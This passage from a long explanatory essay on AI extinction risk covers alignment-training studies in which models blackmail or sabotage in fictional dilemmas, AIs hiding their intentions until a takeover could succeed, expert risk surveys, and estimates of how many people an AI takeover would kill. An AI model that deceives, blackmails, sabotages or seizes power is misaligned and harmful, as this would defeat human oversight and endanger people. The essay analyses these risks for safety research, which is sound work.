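Developers can train bad behaviour away, but the improvement may only hold in situations like those in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied this with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that misbehaved 22% of the time across three kinds of fictional dilemma. These gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

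Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the test lowered the rate only to 15%. When the responses also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The team matched the 1% result with a twenty-eighth of the data by using conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, which were much less like the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

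Training on other material that looked nothing like the test also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on cases like the test was less useful than the scores suggested, because it did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmails in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmails in the test despite not having that training, and it misbehaves far less often than Sonnet 4.5 in situations far from the training data. Opus 4.5's score is therefore better evidence. Training on similar cases makes a misaligned model more likely to pass the test,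 which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, the problem in the o3 experiments. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they say their audits can't rule out Opus 4.5 ever choosing to take catastrophic action. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Alignment training can evidently carry over to situations quite different from those used in training, but developers can't yet rely on this.

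### The first real chance to take over

A method that passes every test must still work in situations that nobody can safely test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". An AI that wants power has a good reason to behave while an attempt to take it would fail, but that reason disappears once an attempt would succeed. Testers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity, and a sufficiently capable AI may see through a fake one.

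The usual reply is that there won't be a single first chance. AI will gain different dangerous abilities at different times, and companies will keep deploying it in more settings with more autonomy. If its tendency to deceive people also changes gradually between generations, some systems will be caught trying to deceive people long before any could take over. There would be no warning only if a model cared about little except taking over, identified with its successors and waited quietly for one of them to be strong enough. Researchers can also observe which alignment methods get worse as models grow.

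But the most useful warnings may stop well before AIs can take over. Suppose misaligned AIs can reliably hide their intentions above one level of capability, and can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the AIs that are bad at hiding, and would have to hope that their methods keep working all the way up to the higher level. They would also have trouble telling whether a new method had removed the bad intentions or just taught the AI to conceal them. And if AI speeds up AI research, AIs might go from the first level to the second in only months.

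The incidents of 2026 fit the gradual picture so far, since agents did reckless things for trivial benefits and people found out. This is a reason to be more optimistic than someone who expects no warning, but a weaker reason to expect developers to fix the underlying cause. Training against a visible failure can leave the rest of the problem in place, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

Doubt about whether results carry over to future systems also makes each test less informative. Suppose there is an even chance that today's results carry over to systems capable of takeover, and that otherwise they are irrelevant. A pass that lowers the probability of misalignment from 30% to 4% for the tested model lowers it only to 17% for future systems. If misaligned models often recognise the test, the probability for future systems falls only to 26%. Someone who starts at 30% should therefore stay well above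 zero even when current models score well.

### What theory adds

Mathematical models can describe systems that don't exist yet, but they require strong assumptions. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model an AI that assigns a value to every possible state of the world, and whose training guarantees that its values are close to human ones. The AI then optimises the world with ever greater power. Its values count as catastrophic if this drives the expected value for humans to the minimum, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation.

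Their simplest model has *N* possible states, and training limits the share of states on which the AI and humans disagree. If humans regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can get through whenever this limit allows even one wrong state, which happens when it is at least 1/*N*. In their example, an AI that controls two railway switches agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. Twenty switches would have over a million settings, so even 99.9999% agreement would not rule out such an error.

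If humans regard *M* states as perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, the threshold rises to (*M* + 1)/*N*, because the AI must be wrong about all the perfect states as well as a terrible one. In a continuous world, no limit on disagreement is strict enough, because the AI's values could match human values except for a very thin spike in value at the worst point. Testers sampling the world at random would almost never hit the spike, but a powerful optimiser would find it.

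A third model gives the AI all the right concerns but lets it weigh them differently than humans do. For example, a restaurant's AI might care about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The AI will still choose an outcome where neither could improve without making the other worse. It could have values that reduce human value to a given low level if and only if one of those outcomes is that bad for humans.

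All these results are about what is possible. Cross and colleagues say that the thin spike is not something an AI would naturally value, and that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a distribution over the values that training produces. Assuming that training favours simple values does not determine this distribution, because how simple a set of values is depends on the language used to describe it. With a suitable choice of language, the probability of any given set of values can be made as large or as small as one likes. The theorems show that close agreement does not guarantee safety, but they do not support a figure like 95%.

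Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, get closer to saying that catastrophe is the normal result. They consider an AI that judges outcomes only, has a fixed objective and is extremely good at pursuing it. An AI acting at random would be useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. An AI that skilfully pursued an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world into something people would hate. To avoid this, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

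(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*v*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *v*))]

Here *V* is the lowest value that counts as safe, and *v* is slightly more than the expected value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. The third variable, *p*, is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

The bound can be small or enormous. With *V* at 0.5, *v* at 0.001 and *p* at one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is less data than the advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used. Marklund and colleagues expect the number of bits to be prohibitive because they think that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case most prove unattainable.

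Their theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by allowing groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement could remain just as large. But human preferences also have patterns across groups. Someone who knows that people dislike blackouts and floods can make a good guess about earthquakes. The theorem would be much more worrying if it still held when such generalisation was modelled realistically.

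Both papers support limiting how hard an AI optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a suitably limited AI does better than one acting at random, even when its objective contains little information. They also suggest updating the objective as the AI acts, which their theorem does not cover. They leave open whether the result applies to current systems, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning. Such a system may only have a collection of habits, or it may behave as if it were maximising something. The o3 experiments are some evidence for the second, since the later snapshot followed the grader's supposed preferences on matters as different as quotation marks and honesty.

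## What surveys and forecasts say, and how far to trust them

Because tests on current models leave so much room for disagreement about future ones, people often ask experts for a probability instead. The answers range from almost zero to almost 100%. Part of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from the wording of the question and the choice of respondents.

### What AI researchers answer

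Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) reports the newest results and sums up the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But the researchers answered in 2024, before the progress and incidents of the past two years.

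In the 2023 round, a random 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents gave the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

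The other respondents got one of two variants of the question, and AI Impacts reports a median of 5% or 10% for each of the three versions. The 10% median was for a variant about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. That outcome is only part of what the first question covers, so it can't be more probable, but its median was twice as high. Naming a mechanism probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, and the next one after 5% is 10%.

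Reporters often shortened the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered people surviving under permanent AI control, so a respondent could have answered 5% even if they expected everyone to survive.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. To limit this, AI Impacts kept the topic vague in its invitations and paid people to respond. Of those who started, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. This check doesn't account for the 85% who never started.

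The stability of the 5% is a little suspicious, because AI changed enormously between 2016 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 5% was already the median for "extremely bad" outcomes in the 2016 round. Perhaps researchers thought this progress had little bearing on the danger, or perhaps people write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The 2016 medians for the five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, also add up to only 80%, so no one with consistent beliefs could hold all five.

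For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers without asking for probabilities. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone who puts extinction at 5% may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. According to AI Impacts, the London survey's response rate was only 4%.

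More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This policy preference doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher could want a slowdown because they put the risk of extinction at 5%, because they put it at 50%, or because they fear cyberattacks. In five American polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults likewise said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

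### Specialists, forecasters and a Harvard audience

People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

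An older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 experts and forecasters in 2022. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the highest group median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75%, from general specialists in existential risk. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. People disagreed even more within the groups. With seven answers of exactly zero excluded, the middle 90% of answers from superforecasters and experts on the topic ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

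The audience of a public event at Harvard University also answered a version of AI Impacts' question, before the event began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a version of it.

| Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
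| Existential-risk summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience | As for the AI researchers, with slightly different wording | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Existential-risk specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% | – |

The language models answered about 10%. Their agreement adds little, because they learned from human writing that includes the surveys themselves.

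The summit's question also covered risks other than AI. One attendee said most of their probability came from indirect effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely. Another would not count humanity as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the world, even without humans as they exist today.

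The choice of respondents matters at least as much. The summit invited people who worked on existential risk, and few people choose that work if they think the risk is one in a million. A critic also complained that the organisers had circulated widely read memos from central figures in the community and then polled the people who had read them. The organisers replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos. Surveys of AI researchers may be biased in the other direction, because people who think AI will kill everyone have a reason not to build it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that these surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

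The Harvard median was about ten times the AI researchers' median, although the questions were nearly the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number. Their question also included the word "unimpeded", which may have made them imagine a world with no policy response. Nobody can tell how much each reason contributed.

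### Hubinger's 10% and the debate of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on training models there and at OpenAI. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

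Estimates like 10% were not new. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). But Hubinger's claim is much stronger than a 10% answer to AI Impacts' question, because it covers only extinction within ten years.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, whose 2023 estimates separated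 takeover from extinction, gave no number but now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

On the other side, Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In August, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, put the probability at 10–20% but also said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

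These figures can't be compared directly because they assume different conditions and cover different periods. Williams's 70% is the risk under one strategy, racing without regulation, so someone who expects regulation could accept it and still give a much lower overall estimate. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, although Shendruk gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk by 2036 would mean only about a 4% risk by the end of 2030.

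### The case against using the numbers

For Shendruk the dates hardly matter, because she regards p(doom) as a hunch with a percent sign. She cites the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have made the most careful version of this objection. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

- A probability can come from past frequencies. Airlines know the risk of a crash because there have been so many flights. AI has never caused an extinction, and no set of past events is similar enough to stand in for one.
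- It can also come from a theory that has passed tests, as weather forecasts come from physics. No such theory leads from facts about AI to a chance of extinction.
- Without data or theory, a forecaster could still earn trust through a good record. But nobody can build up a record on human extinction.
- The numbers are therefore no more credible than anyone else's guess, and governments should not base policy on them.

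The second premise is correct. The theorems on imperfect values discussed above show that catastrophe is possible under certain assumptions, but they don't give its probability. Breaking the catastrophe into steps, as Carlsmith does, doesn't answer the objection either, because people still have to guess each step's probability. The first and third premises are only partly right.

### Base rates from other species and other inventions

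In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries to supply the missing frequencies by looking up how often past events ended badly. The events come from many reference classes, which are kinds of events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. The table gives the results over fifty years.

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a much more capable species arose | 0–67% | 6.7% |
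| Extinction from an invention that looked threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| An AI system of today's kind killing everyone | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The row on inventions gives a frequency for something that has never happened, an invention causing human extinction. Suppose *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which gives extra weight to chances near 0% and near 100%. The estimated chance that the next invention causes extinction is then 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven such inventions give about 6% and 81 give about 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range. Starting with every chance equally likely would instead give 1/(*n* + 2), or about 11% and 1.2%. The estimate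 therefore depends heavily on the starting assumption and on which inventions count as threatening.

Combining the classes in different ways gives a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control is much higher, at 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff expects existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two.

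An obvious objection is that people can pick the reference class that suits their view, such as asteroids for optimists or mammoths for pessimists. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person needs to get a high or low number. I think this reply has some merit, because the high estimates here depend mostly on what humans did to other animals, and that comparison is open to dispute. People design and test AI systems and can train them to be friendly, whereas mammoths had no such influence over humans. The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because asteroids don't make plans, as AI systems might.

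A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is far too wide to settle most arguments. But anyone who puts the risk at practically zero, or at 99.99% as the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy does, needs strong evidence specific to AI, because few of the comparisons support either figure.

### Can anyone score these forecasts?

If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. If everyone is alive in 2036, that will also be only weak evidence about Hubinger's estimate. A 10% risk of extinction implies a 90% chance of survival, and a 0.1% risk implies 99.9%, so survival favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

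Very high risk forecasts with near deadlines are easier to test. Williams gives humanity a 30% chance of surviving three years without regulation or a slowdown, while someone who expects a 10% risk gives it at least a 90% chance. If humanity does survive those three years under those conditions, that would be evidence of at least three to one against Williams's estimate.

Forecasters can also build a record on related questions, and their record so far is poor. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, but AI reached it in July 2025.

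These misses are a reason to distrust very low estimates of AI risk that depend on slow progress. They don't show that the superforecasters were wrong about what happens once capable AI exists. A good record on ordinary questions also doesn't show that a forecaster's tiny probabilities are accurate. Showing that events a forecaster puts at 0.1% are rarer than 1% would take about 300 independent questions, none of which came true.

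Smaller disasters are a better test of forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project, involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems predict AI-caused losses ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The AI forecasters put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years and adjust their trust in the rest. This works best if large disasters have the same causes as small ones. It would work badly for a misaligned system that behaves well until it can take over, because such a system might cause no small disasters first.

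The third premise holds for extinction itself, but not for many of the beliefs behind an extinction forecast. For example, if someone expects AI to progress slowly or agents to stay inside their test environments, events can publicly prove them wrong.

### Every policy implies a range of probabilities

Governments still have to act, and refusing to use a probability doesn't make the choice independent of it. Suppose a slowdown would cost 0.5% of the future's value and remove a quarter of the risk of extinction. It reduces expected loss if

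risk × 1/4 > 0.5%

which means a risk above 2%. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the slowdown is acting as if the risk were below 2%, unless it uses some rule other than expected loss. (Such rules come up later.) Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that policy can ignore the probability of extinction.

They can fairly reply that this doesn't make any estimate more reliable. The median AI researcher, the summit attendees and Hubinger are above the 2% threshold, the superforecasters are below it, and Freitas-Groff's averages fall on both sides. An average of these numbers would depend mostly on how many people from each group the organisers had invited.

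The same numbers are good enough for judging measures that sacrifice less. If better monitoring sacrificed 0.001% of the future's value and removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%, and almost every estimate here is higher than that. Rough probabilities can therefore support precautions that sacrifice little, but the case for or against a slowdown that sacrifices much more has to rest on arguments about alignment and containment, and on what the slowdown would achieve.

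Harford also complains that even an accurate forecast can leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. A mainframe company once forecast the demand for computing power without asking whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. P(doom) has the same defect, because it averages over the strategies people want to compare.

Organisers could instead ask experts to estimate the risk under each strategy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to this. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things went on as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, that fell to five, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane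 Katrina cost, so we can learn very little about extinction from the percentages. But the comparison between the two scenarios may be more trustworthy than either figure, since an expert who is too pessimistic about both can still be right about how much the mitigations would help.

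## How many people would die in an AI takeover

An AI takeover might kill everyone, kill some people, or leave most people alive but powerless. The difference matters a great deal if severity is measured by deaths. Suppose a strategy carries a 20% risk of takeover. If a takeover kills everyone, the expected death toll is 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. It falls to about 800 million if a takeover kills half of humanity on average.

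### Three causes of death

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, breaks the question down by cause. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of people in expectation. He gives a 25% chance of extinction, meaning that every human dies because of the takeover within 300 years. He counts people as dead if they are changed without their consent in ways they would consider as bad as dying. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

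AIs might kill people, for example with a pandemic, to make a takeover more likely to succeed or to make it easier to hold on to power afterwards. Greenblatt thinks they could kill almost nobody or most people for these reasons. He expects more deaths if the AIs are fairly weak, because they would have more to fear from humans.

People might also die as a by-product of what the AIs build after taking over. Very fast industrial growth could boil the oceans, or the AIs could take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Finally, some AIs might want people dead, perhaps because training left them with strange preferences about humans. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the fate of the people now alive.

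| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Greenblatt's other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; 30% of people die in expectation |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die in expectation |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

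0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't derive the 35%, but it fits his other numbers. They imply that if humanity survives, the AIs' expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover itself about 21%, and AIs that want people dead perhaps 3%. If these risks are independent, about 36% of people die in total.

### Would a little concern for people be enough?

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive. His estimate of the deaths is much lower because keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the AIs' resources. An AI could put people in shelters while it expanded, which would probably delay it by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. A delay would lose the AI some resources because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of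 what the AI could eventually use. Even preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth.

The AI might make this sacrifice because it cares a little about people, or in exchange for something it wants. It could make that exchange with aliens it meets later, or with a civilisation it never meets, through "acausal trade", in which each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same.

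Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive of this kind and an 80% chance that a small motive is enough, for a combined 68% chance of avoiding mass death from expansion. He raises this to about 75% because he also sees about a 30% chance of a much stronger motive and some chance that the AIs don't want to expand quickly.

The 85% is the most disputed number. One commenter agrees that a little concern would be enough but sees only a 10–15% chance that an AI would have it. The commenter argues that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. With 10–15% in place of 85%, Greenblatt's calculation gives only about a 10% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

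Greenblatt's later estimates depend heavily on trade. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he gives a 35% chance that AIs care enough for their own reasons to spare most people, and a 75% chance that trade gives them enough reason to do so. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost the same as before. But someone who considers trade with aliens and unseen civilisations too speculative to count would be left with 35%, and would have to expect expansion to kill most people. In the same discussion, Greenblatt slightly raised his own estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people, to about 35%.

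Another commenter objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a slight share of your resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy, and an AI might always prefer the galaxy. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, but asking an AI for that sunlight is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

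Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of concern that leads someone to do something because it takes few resources. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. In the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano similarly argues that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The Arnault example shows that having to give up only a tiny share of one's resources isn't enough without a motive, which Greenblatt accepts. The other examples show that humans can have such motives, but AIs may be very different.

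In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny fraction of concern for humans would spare humanity, but considers getting it "basically the same problem" as getting complete concern. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, argues that this is because an AI could care about people in many wrong ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or edit people to suit its own taste, as humans might edit parasites out of nature. It might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes.

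People survive in many of the supplement's examples, such as a world permanently governed by the values of the 2020s. The argument is therefore better evidence that survivors would have a bad future than that everyone would die.

An impatient AI might not act on its concern for people, even if it was the right kind of concern. An AI that discounted the future at 5% a year would lose about 0.4% of what it values by waiting a month. That loss is about four million times as large as a billionth, so a concern for people that small would not outweigh it. Greenblatt accepts this, but points out that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

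Competition between AIs is probably a bigger problem. As a group, the AIs would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but one of them could lose most of its share if its rivals used those days to grab resources. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid it by agreeing to expand more slowly, but they could also agree to divide everything among themselves and leave nothing for humans. Coordination therefore helps people only if some of the AIs insist on sparing them.

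### The case that everyone dies

Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI would use the energy stored in living things, and anything it left alone would freeze once it had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. People might also build a second superintelligence to compete with it, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than guarding against that.

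Christiano, who puts the chance of mass death after a takeover at about 50%, replies that the post poorly explains why the figure isn't 1%. He worries most about conflict between AIs, then about weak AIs that kill people to win and AIs with goals that leave no room for people, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources. Another commenter adds that guarding people would also take few resources, even with several superintelligent police officers for every human.

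Soares answers that he was arguing only about indifferent AIs. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects such an AI to build an optimised imitation of humans, which he counts as killing us. He also finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. So some of the disagreement is about what counts as death.

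Soares also expects a single AI to win quickly, without long fights over resources. If he is right, the main cause of death that Christiano predicts disappears, and people's survival depends mostly on that AI's goals. If many AIs gain power gradually, more people may die in the struggle. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI could safely leave humanity alive during a takeover only if it became overwhelmingly strong very fast, which Greenblatt considers unlikely. Greenblatt replies that an AI could also build up power slowly, and that mass killing along the way would provoke a stronger response.

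He also points out that human coups kill surprisingly few people. This comparison is weak because coup leaders usually need people to rule and may fear sanctions, whereas an AI with enough robots would need neither subjects nor trading partners.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. Greenblatt thinks even a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. A researcher at the think tank RAND, writing in Scientific American, hypothesizes that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. This supports a low estimate for extinction during the takeover itself, such as Greenblatt's 5%. The argument is weaker for the years afterwards, because being dispersed wouldn't protect people if the oceans boiled.

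### Levin's 89%

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. Levin thinks AI will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If an AI were about to boil the oceans, people would fight back, and they would either stop it early or be exterminated. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly.

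Levin also argues that few combinations of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. He compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He doubts that a rogue AI would carefully weigh what it would give up by sparing people, because today's AIs often behave irrationally when they defy humans.

These are good reasons to expect extreme outcomes, but they don't determine the average death toll. If half of all takeovers killed everyone and the other half killed nobody, the expected death toll would still be 50% of the population.

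The 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. Levin gives a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant of humanity in zoo-like conditions, 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. He doesn't show how he gets 89% from these figures, but it follows if only the first two groups count as takeovers and half of the people die in the second: (29 + 4)/37. That would leave out every takeover that kills fewer than 1% of people. If such takeovers made up 20 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths would be 33/57, or 58%, not far from Greenblatt's estimate.

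### Failed attempts

An AI could also kill many people in a failed takeover attempt. Greenblatt counts those deaths only if a takeover eventually follows, so a full count of deaths from misalignment has to include deaths from the other failed attempts. He expects mass deaths to be more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because at least one is then more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic.

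According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a misaligned model might attempt a takeover even with a small chance of success, because companies typically shut models down after a fairly short time and waiting could leave it with no chance. Such an attempt would have to involve violence or the threat of it. A model that had escaped its developer's control could wait and grow stronger, and its takeover might be less violent.

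Suppose a strategy carries a 20% risk of takeover and a 20% risk of a failed attempt that kills 5% of people. If a takeover would kill 50% of people in expectation, as Greenblatt estimates, then takeovers add 10% of humanity to the expected deaths and failed attempts add 1%, which is about 80 million people. A failed attempt might also persuade governments to be more careful. Better defences against pandemics would save lives in failed attempts even if they could not prevent a takeover.

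### Losing control without violence

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AIs gain by paying or trading with humans, as long as they mostly keep their side of the deals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control in roughly this way. Economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, for instance, about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would no longer need workers, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose to those that didn't.

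This process might not kill anyone. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through benefits or investments but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities. That could lead to human extinction even if no AI attacks anyone.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so they may organise against it long before they lose control. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this, arguing that resistance would be difficult because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. If Jedlička is right, a peaceful slide into powerlessness is less likely, but there wouldn't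 necessarily be fewer deaths, because resistance could also lead to a major social conflict.

### When the death toll should change a decision

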